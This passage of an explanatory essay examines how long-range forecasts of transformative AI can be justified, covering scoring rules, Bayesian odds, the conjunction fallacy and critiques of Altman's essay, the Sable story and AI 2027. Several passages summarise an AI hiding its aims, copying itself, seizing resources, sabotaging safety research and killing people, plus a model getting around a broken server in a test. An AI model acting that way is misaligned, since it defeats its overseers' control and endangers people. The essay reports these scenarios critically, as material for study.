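# Justifying long-range forecasts of transformative technology, including AI

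## What a long-range forecast claims and what could support it

A long-range forecast is a prediction about events ten or more years ahead. The ten-year cutoff is a convention, and no definition is generally accepted (EA Forum, *Long-range forecasting*). Muehlhauser (2019) used this cutoff in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. People make such forecasts about population, energy, climate, war and technology. A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it reaches.

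Many of the largest claims in technology forecasts now concern artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect AI to bring abundance, meaning that most goods and services people want would be cheap and available to nearly everyone. Others expect catastrophe, or economic growth so fast that ordinary economics stops applying. Much of the argument is about transformative AI, which is AI whose effects on society are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can check these claims yet, so for now we can judge them only by the reasons given for them.

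A single prediction can contain several claims. In July 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, predicted that within ten years robots would help to bring such "amazing abundance" that money would become meaningless, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Part of this is a claim that machines could make more than people can consume, which a working prototype or an argument from physics can support. Musk also thinks this is probable. A prototype is not enough to support that claim, because a forecaster has to weigh other ways things could go, such as robots staying expensive or electricity running short. His ten-year timeline requires evidence about how quickly the change could happen. "Abundance" also implies that the result would be good for people, which depends on who gets the goods.

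People can hold some of these claims without the others. In an earlier version, which Fortune (2025) reported, Musk said only that money would stop being relevant "if you go out long enough", which sets no date by which he could be proved wrong. The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the 2036 prediction with a condition, "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, interprets this to mean that Khosla sees producing goods and distributing them as separate problems. The claims in predictions of catastrophe also need to be separated. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about possibility that doesn't specify a probability or a date.

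Dates matter more than they seem to, because probabilities accumulate. If an event has probability *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

With *f* at 1%, the probability of the event is about 10% over ten years and 63.4% over a hundred. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the hundred-year figure for an imagined 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. If no date is mentioned, one person can therefore call the event "unlikely" and another call it "likely" even though they agree on the yearly risk.

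### From a slogan to a forecast

Musk's prediction is hard to judge right or wrong, since people in 2036 may well disagree about whether money still matters. A scorable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are stated rules for deciding whether it came true.

The World Bank publishes a quantity that would serve for abundance. Its Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach $28 per person per day. Someone living on $14 a day counts as 2 and someone on $7 as 4, so gains to the poor move the average most. The gap was close to 13 in 1981 and is 4.5 in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction*. If everyone had exactly $28, it would be 1. An abundance forecast could then read:

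> There is a 10% probability that the global Prosperity Gap for 2036 will be 1.5 or lower, measured against $28 per person per day in constant 2021 international dollars, according to the last estimate the World Bank publishes before the end of 2039.

The 10% is a placeholder for the arithmetic that follows, not an estimate. The other numbers let us compare the forecast with the past, which the word "abundance" alone would not. Going from 4.5 to 1.5 means a threefold fall in ten years, and the last fall of nearly that size took 45 years. The gap would have to shrink by about 10% a year, compared with an average of a little over 2% since 1981.

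The fine print is there because the statistics behind a forecast can change. International dollars adjust for inflation and for differences in living costs, and the Bank updates the prices behind them from time to time. The prosperity standard used to be $25 in 2017 prices, which the World Bank's *Global Prosperity Gap* describes as close to a typical income in a country just entering high-income status. In June 2025 the Bank added 125 million people to its count of the extremely poor because it had raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day, not because the world had become poorer (Our World in Data, 2025). A forecast that didn't specify the line could come true or fail because of a revision like that. The wait until 2039 has a similar purpose, since the global figure for the year of release is extrapolated from older household surveys using growth forecasts (Our World in Data, *Prosperity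 gap*, 2026).

Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" for criteria of this kind. The criteria are too loose if someone who could see the future would still have to ask what a term means. The forecast above nearly passes, but it needs a fallback in case the World Bank stops publishing the series, which becomes more likely the longer the lead time.

It is also a much weaker claim than Musk's. Plenty of people in rich countries already live on more than $28 a day and still care about money. So a gap of 3 in 2036 would be strong evidence against his prediction, but a gap of 1.4 would not show that he was right. The forecast also doesn't mention AI, and the gap could close for other reasons.

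### Weighing evidence by odds

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and then learns something new. How far should the number move? The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a form of the theorem that amounts to this:

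posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

Suppose that by 2029 shops sell a household robot that reliably does most chores and costs as much as a small car. The forecaster judges this three times as probable in a world on course for a gap of 1.5 as in a world that is not. The odds that the world is on that course then triple from 1/9 to 3/9, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

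Now suppose a studio releases a detailed film about daily life in 2036, with robot kitchens and free housing. The studio would have made the film whether or not such a world was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the probability stays at 10%. This holds no matter how striking the film is or how many people see it.

The same question applies to predictions by prominent people. Lichtenberg points out that Musk and Khosla have large financial stakes in AI. If Musk would predict abundance whether or not it was coming, his prediction has a likelihood ratio near 1. The ratio may be somewhat higher because he knows things about Tesla's robots that outsiders do not, but that knowledge would be better evidence than his confidence.

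A claim can also remain improbable despite strong evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether a randomly chosen American alive on January 1, 2000 died during that year. The starting probability is 0.87%. Learning that the person was 75 or older is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but it raises the probability only to 8.2%. Someone who ignores the starting probability will badly overestimate the result.

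In that example the ratio comes from death records. A doctor can calculate the ratio for a medical test from its results in patients whose condition is known. No comparable records exist for abundance, because nobody has observed a set of past worlds that did and did not reach it. The 3 in the robot example is therefore a judgment, but writing it down lets two people who disagree find out whether they differ about the starting odds or about how strongly the robot counts as evidence.

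### The view from inside a case and from outside it

Forecasters can get their starting odds from an inside view or an outside view. With the inside view, they reason from the causes at work in the case itself, such as the cost of robots, the supply of chips, and the companies' plans. With the outside view, they first set those details aside and look at how comparable cases turned out. The comparable cases form a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate.

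In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which means predicting from plans and scenarios while neglecting statistics on past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw an example in 1976, when he was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. The members guessed that a complete draft would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert had known this before guessing, but still gave an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished about eight years later.

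The outside view has its own weakness, because the base rate depends on which cases someone chooses. Tetlock and colleagues asked which countries would become declared nuclear powers and counted five changes among 42 country questions over 25 years, a base rate of 12%. They chose countries for which this was a serious question. If they had included all the others, such as Iceland and Fiji, the rate would have been far lower.

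The choice is even harder for AI. Khosla argues that earlier inventions such as the microprocessor amplified human brainpower, whereas AI replaces it. If he is right, the record of earlier inventions may be a poor guide. But people with a plan usually believe their case is special, as the curriculum team did, so forecasters need separate evidence that AI is different before they set aside the base rate.

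### Scoring forecasts, and waiting for the scores

One standard way to grade probabilities once the outcomes are known is to check their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about seven in ten of them happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, describes two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

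The Brier score picks up the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. The first rain forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.25. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Exaggerating your confidence worsens your expected score under this rule. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, they can expect 0.25, the same score they would get by answering 50% to everything.

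In a 2015 talk for the Long Now Foundation, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing forecasters, gave a 70% probability that US national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities in 2025 as in 2005. The forecast specifies a quantity, a date and a probability, and it is now due. But many of the estimates are secret, so outsiders may never learn whether it came true.

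A single score would be weak evidence about Tetlock's judgment anyway, because events with a 30% chance often happen and it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Weather forecasters get a result every day, but long-range forecasters can wait decades. Tetlock and colleagues could not fully score questions from 1988 and 1997 until 2022, and one of their questions, about nuclear war, runs until 2097. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts are a poor substitute, since many are too vague to judge or have no stated confidence. A new experiment on forecasting methods would take at least ten years to produce results. So people who make long-range forecasts get little of the practice and correction that improve judgment elsewhere.

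### From capability to welfare

Breaking a long forecast into stages helps a little, because the early stages can be checked sooner. A forecast of abundance through AI has four stages. First, AI systems must become capable of the work. Second, firms, governments and households must deploy them. Third, deployment must have large economic effects, such as faster growth or lower prices. Fourth, those effects must improve welfare for most people, not only for the owners of the AI systems.

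Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that forecasts about AI and the economy unavoidably combine the first two stages, capability and diffusion. Their survey separates these stages with conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if some other event occurred. They described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and told respondents that it covered what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If it happened, they expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year, compared with a median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. These forecasts are opinions and could be wrong, but they show that someone can believe AI will become this capable and still expect fairly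 ordinary growth.

Growth can also fail to improve welfare, so looking only at output may make a bad outcome seem good. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while workers' wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

The probability of the whole chain is a product, in which each stage is conditional on the ones before it:

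P(all four) = P(capability) × P(deployment, given capability) × P(economic effect, given both) × P(welfare, given all three)

Multiplying invented values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 gives a little over 10%, although no stage is less than 50% likely. Abundance might also arrive without AI, which would add to its total probability. Catastrophe might need fewer steps, since one system could perhaps do great harm without wide deployment. But the whole chain can never be more probable than its least probable stage. People often judge otherwise, an error called the conjunction fallacy, especially when they hear the stages as a story.

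## How vivid imagery raises belief without adding evidence

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They had 142 students read a sketch of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, yet 85% picked it. Feminism fits the sketch, and the students seem to have judged how well each statement matched Linda instead of how probable it was.

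### The invasion of Poland

Professional forecasters made the same kind of error about world events. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few large estimates, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together.

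The forecasters also put the probability of a 30% fall in US oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate study of 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

In each of these pairs, the added event is a plausible cause of the other. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether this mattered by asking students about a man drawn at random from a health survey. When the choices were "has had a heart attack" and "has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% thought the combination more probable. When the age was a different man's, only 29% did. The researchers suggest that people find it natural to judge how probable an effect would be if its cause had already happened. A diplomatic break would be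 fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher probability raises the estimate for the two events together.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters can't have read the plain question as "a break without an invasion", because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. A better defense is that the mention of Poland reminded people of a route to a break that they had overlooked, which would be a sensible reason to raise an estimate. But the plain question also covered that route, so the two averages still can't both be right. Either average or both could be wrong, and the experiment can't show which.

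Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, so their percentages don't show how often people make it in ordinary life. The error rate also depends heavily on wording. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students gave the combination a higher percentage than the heart attack alone. Only 25% made the error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Forecasters could use this method by asking in how many of 100 imagined futures an event occurs.

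### Longer descriptions of the same event

The Poland scenario adds an event with "and", which makes the forecast narrower. Detail can also raise an estimate when it leaves the event exactly as broad as before. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. To explain such results, Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is then

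P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose someone assigns a support of 1 to "an AI catastrophe" and 9 to "no AI catastrophe", and so judges the probability of catastrophe to be 10%. A speaker then replaces the first description with "an engineered pandemic, a war between automated armies, a collapse of the power grid, or any other AI catastrophe". Each item brings something to mind, and the support rises to 2. The judged probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the two descriptions cover the same futures.

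Describing the alternative in more detail has the opposite effect. If a second speaker lists ways catastrophe might fail to happen, such as slow progress, effective safeguards or a treaty, support for the alternative might rise from 9 to 14. If the description of catastrophe stays short, its judged probability then falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but *Support Theory* reports experiments that confirm both effects. The effects were larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which fits the heart attack results.

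The longer description may still give the better estimate. If someone had forgotten about pandemics, a list that includes them may correct an underestimate.

### Imagining an event once, and then again

Imagining an event can also make people think it more likely, without their hearing any new detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record.

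Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined. They answered no differently from those who had only imagined it, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on coming up with reasons. Carroll attributes it to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. The instruction to imagine Carter winning has a likelihood ratio of 1, because Carroll would have given it whoever was going to win.

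People usually encounter a striking picture of the future many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied how repeatedly imagining an event affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. For each of 90 combinations, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine a happy, unhappy or neutral encounter that could happen within five years. A day later, the students imagined half of the encounters four times and the other half once, then rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

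Repeated imagining raised the average plausibility rating of unhappy encounters from 2.27 to 2.77 and of happy ones from 2.47 to 2.81. Ratings of neutral ones rose from 2.66 to 2.79, a difference that could be due to chance. A later experiment, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, also found higher plausibility ratings for events that people had imagined often, 2.93 compared with 2.60. Since the combinations were random, imagining one of them again gave the students no new information about their future.

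Both hopeful and frightening images had this effect, so it could inflate belief in abundance as well as in catastrophe. The evidence is limited, though, because Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than probability. They feared that probability ratings for such odd events would all cluster near zero. The emotional encounters also started out less plausible than the neutral ones, and repetition only made them equally plausible. Perhaps people discount emotional events at first and stop doing so after imagining them repeatedly. Plausibility rose most in the students whose excitement or alarm also rose most (a correlation of 0.59), but this doesn't show that the feeling caused the belief.

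### Memories as material for forecasts

What do people draw on when they imagine something that has never happened to them? Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, answer with a model of memory. When a person thinks about an event, memories compete for attention, and those that resemble the event have an advantage. If *S*(*e*) is the similarity between memory *e* and the event, the probability of recalling *e* is

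*r*(*e*) = *S*(*e*) / (sum of *S* over all memories)

The person then uses the recalled memory to simulate the event, and succeeds with a probability *σ*(*e*) that is higher for more similar memories. The estimate from memory is the sum of *r*(*e*) × *σ*(*e*). People may also know a relevant statistic, *π*, so across a population the average estimate mixes the two:

estimate = (1 − *θ*) × *π* + *θ* × (estimate from memory)

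Here *θ* is the share of the time that people rely on memories instead of the statistic.

The model counts things learned from the media as memories, so it can be applied to a film. Suppose the statistic is 2% and *θ* is one half. A person has nine memories that barely resemble the event, each with a similarity of 0.1 and a 2% chance of supporting a simulation. Their estimate is 2%. Then they watch a film about the event. The film has a similarity of 0.8 and a 50% chance of supporting a simulation. It makes up almost half of what they recall, so the estimate from memory rises to about 25% and the combined estimate rises to 13%. These numbers are again invented. Bordalo and colleagues did not test films.

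They did test other memories in 2020, when they surveyed 4,525 Americans about the then-new risk of dying from COVID-19. The median guess for the share of infected people who would die was 3.3%, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%. People who had recently been in hospital for something other than COVID guessed 11.8% on average, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. People who gave high estimates of how many Americans have red hair also gave high estimates for COVID deaths. These are only correlations, and a hospital stay might teach someone a little about how dangerous infections are.

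A follow-up experiment with 3,000 people gives firmer evidence. The researchers prompted three randomly chosen groups to each recall a different experience (identity theft, financial trouble or the loss of a loved one to illness) and gave a fourth group no prompt. Everyone then estimated the risk that a major cyberattack would significantly affect them, or people like them, within five years. The identity theft prompt raised estimates by 0.15 standard deviations and the financial prompt by 0.14, while the prompt about losing a loved one had no clear effect. These results roughly match how similar participants thought each experience was to a cyberattack. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated identity theft 5.95, financial trouble 3.22 and losing a loved one 1.95.

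The effects are modest, but they show that probability estimates can change without relevant new information. Remembering an old struggle to pay the bills tells a person nothing about hackers. The study also shows why one image can crowd out others. Among participants who seemed to rely more on memory, a prompt that closely resembled a cyberattack weakened the influence of their other experiences.

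### Stories about the reader's own life

Software can now produce a different story for each reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. Participants give details about themselves, and a language model writes an opening from these details and plans a plot. Whenever a participant pauses, the model suggests short continuations, which the participant can accept or ignore.

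The first of two experiments, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to US science funding. People in the main group spent about six minutes on a story in which they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story about the same issue, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

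| Effect of the personalized story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Closeness here means how near a risk feels to one's own life. Participants rated, for instance, how clearly they could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the issue felt. The policy questions covered topics like spending priorities and whether participants would vote against a politician who wanted cuts. None of the outcome questions measured how likely participants thought the event was. So the experiments show that personalized stories can make a risk feel closer and sometimes change what people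 want done about it, but they don't show that the stories change how likely people think it is. Someone could reasonably support more spending on satellite security after realizing how bad an attack would be, while thinking an attack no more likely than before.

Some participants did learn facts, and many were surprised by how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Detail also put some people off. The 14-month wait was among the features participants most often praised and most often criticized, and one person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". So extra detail doesn't always make a story more convincing, even though it did for the Istanbul forecasters.

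Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects right after the writing task, so the effects may fade. None of the experiments described so far tested a forecast ten or more years ahead. Imagery might matter more for such forecasts because people have fewer facts to check it against, but this is a guess.

### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks like a safe bet. The chance that all eight happen is

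0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this misleads planners too. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps looks stronger than it is, because it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely.

This calculation can also make a story look too improbable. It is exact only if each 80% is conditional on the earlier steps. If the 80% figures are separate estimates for each step, multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, and in technology they often have a common cause. Imagine that there is a 75% chance that progress in AI stays fast, in which case each step has a 95% chance. If progress slows, each has a 35% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But the chance of all eight is now

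0.75 × 0.95⁸ + 0.25 × 0.35⁸ ≈ 0.50

which is three times as high as before. If the steps always happened together or not at all, it would be 80%.

A second way to underestimate is to judge one route when several lead to the same result. With five independent routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41%. A critic who shows that each route is improbable has therefore not shown that the result is improbable. But routes can overlap as well. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, the total can't be higher than the probability of that breakthrough, no matter how many routes someone lists.

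### Two passages without their imagery

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky advises readers to treat every added detail as a burden. He thinks the word "and" should have alarmed the Istanbul forecasters and led them to cut their estimate by at least a factor of four. He also suggests measuring the "absurdity" of a claim in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If one claim has a probability of 1/2 (one bit) and an unrelated claim has a probability of 1/16 (four bits), the probability of both is 1/32 (five bits). People tend to average the absurdity of the two claims when they should add it. Yudkowsky also advises asking how anyone knows each detail of a story. For example, if a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China breaks a treaty, he would ask why the country is China.

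The same treatment works on hopeful passages. *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI head Sam Altman, describes a 2030s in which people still swim in lakes, and science might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting on space colonies the next. It also describes humanoid robots that dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots. Without the lakes and the space colonies, the following claims remain.

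| Claim | Support that Altman gives in the essay |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s | He argues that current AI already beats people at many tasks. He gives no forecast of energy supply. |
| AI will speed up research, including research on AI | Scientists tell him they are two or three times as productive as before. |
| Robots will run the supply chain that makes robots | He introduces this with "if", and says that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. |
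| The cost of intelligence will fall to near the cost of electricity | He reasons that this will follow once machines build data centers, and gives a figure for the electricity that one ChatGPT query uses. |
| People will be better off | He notes that people adapted to earlier technologies. He also makes it depend on solving safety problems and sharing access widely. |

The scientists' reports are evidence, though people often misjudge their own productivity. The claim about robots would matter most for growth, but the essay supports it only by saying that robots would change the pace of progress if they could build robots. That is true, but the essay gives little evidence of how likely such robots are by the 2030s.

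Yudkowsky himself wrote a vivid catastrophe story for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky founded. The story, in the middle of the book, is about an AI called Sable that hides its aims from the company that trained it, copies itself to other computers, and gets hold of money and human helpers. It later spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, so that people come to depend on AI for treatments and on robots for labor. In the end it no longer needs people, and they die out. The story assumes each of these steps, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for in earlier chapters.

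| Claim | Where the book argues for it |
|---|---|
| Developers will build an AI with goals they did not choose | "Grown, Not Crafted" argues that developers train AI systems without understanding what is inside them. "You Don't Get What You Train For" compares training with evolution, which favored reproduction but produced people who use birth control. |
| The AI will pursue its goals persistently | "Learning to Want" argues that training for success rewards persistence. An example is an OpenAI model that got around a broken server during a security test. |
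| It will have no reason to keep people alive | "Its Favorite Things" argues that for most possible goals, people are not the best means. |
| It will win a conflict with humanity | "We'd Lose" argues that a much smarter opponent would find methods that people can't foresee. |

This is more support than Altman's shorter essay offers, and it would be just as strong without the virus and the stolen money. Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would go differently from their story. They argue that many routes lead to the same outcome, which can therefore be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a beginner who plays a strong chess program will lose, though nobody can predict the moves.

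But all of those routes depend on the first claims in the table. The comparison with evolution shows that a training process can produce goals that differ from its target, so the danger is possible. The book's title makes a much stronger claim, that extinction would be nearly certain if anyone built superhuman AI with current methods. To accept that, a reader has to be nearly sure of every step the routes share, and a comparison with one other process can't justify that much confidence.

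### Fiction as evidence, and "something like this"

Yudkowsky had warned against relying on stories long before he wrote about Sable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that conversations about AI keep starting from films such as *The Terminator*. People discuss the film as though it had really happened and ask why things should turn out differently this time, even though few of them take it for a prophecy. A novelist can't write that something happens with a probability of 30%. Each scene needs one outcome, and the novelist chooses it to make a good story. People who start from the film and adjust tend to stay too close to it and neglect futures that nobody has filmed.

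His warning also applies to Sable and to earlier fictional catastrophes. Paul Ehrlich, for instance, illustrated his 1968 forecasts of mass famine with invented scenarios. Such a scenario can't count as evidence for the forecast it illustrates.

One reader replied to *Burdensome Details* that most people who describe a detailed future mean that "something like this will happen". On this view, *Frankenstein* is a way of explaining the dangers of reckless experiments to people who find abstract statements hard to follow, and nobody expects its plot to come true. The reply is fair, and it means the claim to judge is that some future in a large family of similar ones will happen, which may be far more probable than any one of them. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress from 2025, can be read the same way.

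But the writer then has to say how closely a future must resemble the story to count. Would a future be "like" Sable's if an AI stole money and caused an epidemic, but people shut it down? Without a stated threshold, the writer can count almost any bad news as a success, and readers may assume details that the writer did not mean to predict. The reader who brought up *Frankenstein* conceded the second risk. The writer can fix both problems by putting resolution criteria next to the story.

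Stories can also bring up possibilities that people have neglected. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object only to using scenarios as the main tool for judging probability. A forecaster who had never considered that an invasion could lead a country to break off diplomatic relations should change their estimate after hearing the scenario. Someone who learns from a story that card payments depend on satellites has a claim to check, and if it is true, it can justify a change of mind even after the story is forgotten.

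A forecaster who uses a story this way can guard against overrating it by describing the alternatives in equal detail. Altman's robots might stay expensive or unreliable, or be delayed for years by permits and power supply. In the Sable story, the company might notice the theft, or training might produce an AI without such strong goals. Support theory predicts that working out how these alternatives could happen will lower estimates for the original stories. The exercise adds no evidence either, but it keeps one outcome from seeming more likely merely because it was described more fully.

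## Detailed scenarios offered as forecasts

The oil company Shell made planning with scenarios famous in the early 1970s. Its planners wrote several stories about the future of oil, including some in which producing countries restricted supply and one in which growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's managers had already thought through a disruption of that kind. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating the method, uses Shell as its main example. It cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener, who defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points.

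Planners in this tradition want each story to be plausible, meaning only that it could happen, and they want the stories to differ in structure. They don't rank them by probability. A workshop often picks the two most uncertain factors and combines two outcomes of each into four stories. For Shell, the factors could have been whether the oil cartel held together and whether the Middle East stayed at peace.

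Shell's success is therefore weak evidence that its planners could forecast. Their scenarios included both a crisis and continued growth, so one of them would have looked right either way. The same goes for the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built. Starting from relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, it generated eight stories, which together put five pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. But the program gave no probabilities, and the researchers tested it after those wars had begun.

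Philip Tetlock asked some of the experts he studied for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) to work through detailed scenarios for several outcomes, only one of which could happen, and then to give each outcome a probability. Their probabilities added up to more than one, although the total for such outcomes can't exceed one. Experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory were more prone to this error, even though they were usually the better forecasters.

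Support theory would explain the result. Suppose an analyst gives a country a 50% chance of staying as it is, a 30% chance of reform and a 20% chance of breaking up. The analyst then writes detailed stories about reform and breakup, and raises their chances to 45% and 35%. Writing the stories doesn't prompt the analyst to lower the 50%, so the total is now 130%. Dividing everything by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% but leaves breakup at 27%, up from 20%, even if the analyst has learned nothing new.

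### One story as a best guess

Unlike Shell's scenarios, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was written with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered it as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

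In the story, AI systems become better at programming through 2026 and begin to speed up AI research. China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027. During that year the systems improve themselves until they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff at the American company notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and ends up with an AI that has the goals the company intended.

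The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to the end. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

In 2021, Kokotajlo pointed out that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. Writing in order guards against this, but it did not produce the date in the title. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began. Moving it by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The team did most of its numerical work on timing later, mainly to explain its reasoning. The story and the timing forecasts published with it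 are therefore not independent sources, even where they agree.

Choosing the likeliest event at each step also has a flaw, which Lifland illustrates with an event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month the best guess is that it won't happen, so a story built from best guesses never includes it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

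A story that picks the most likely event for each month will have too few surprises. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more, but each one would have been improbable and easy for critics to attack. The story already had some improbable details. Lifland recalls that the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

The team added the second ending later to show how things could go well. They first tried to write a version in which solving the safety problems took much longer than a few months, but according to Lifland, they could not find political events that would allow such a long delay and still seem realistic. Writing the scenario thus gave them evidence that a long pause would be difficult, though their failure may partly reflect the limits of what one small group could imagine.

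### The most likely year and the median

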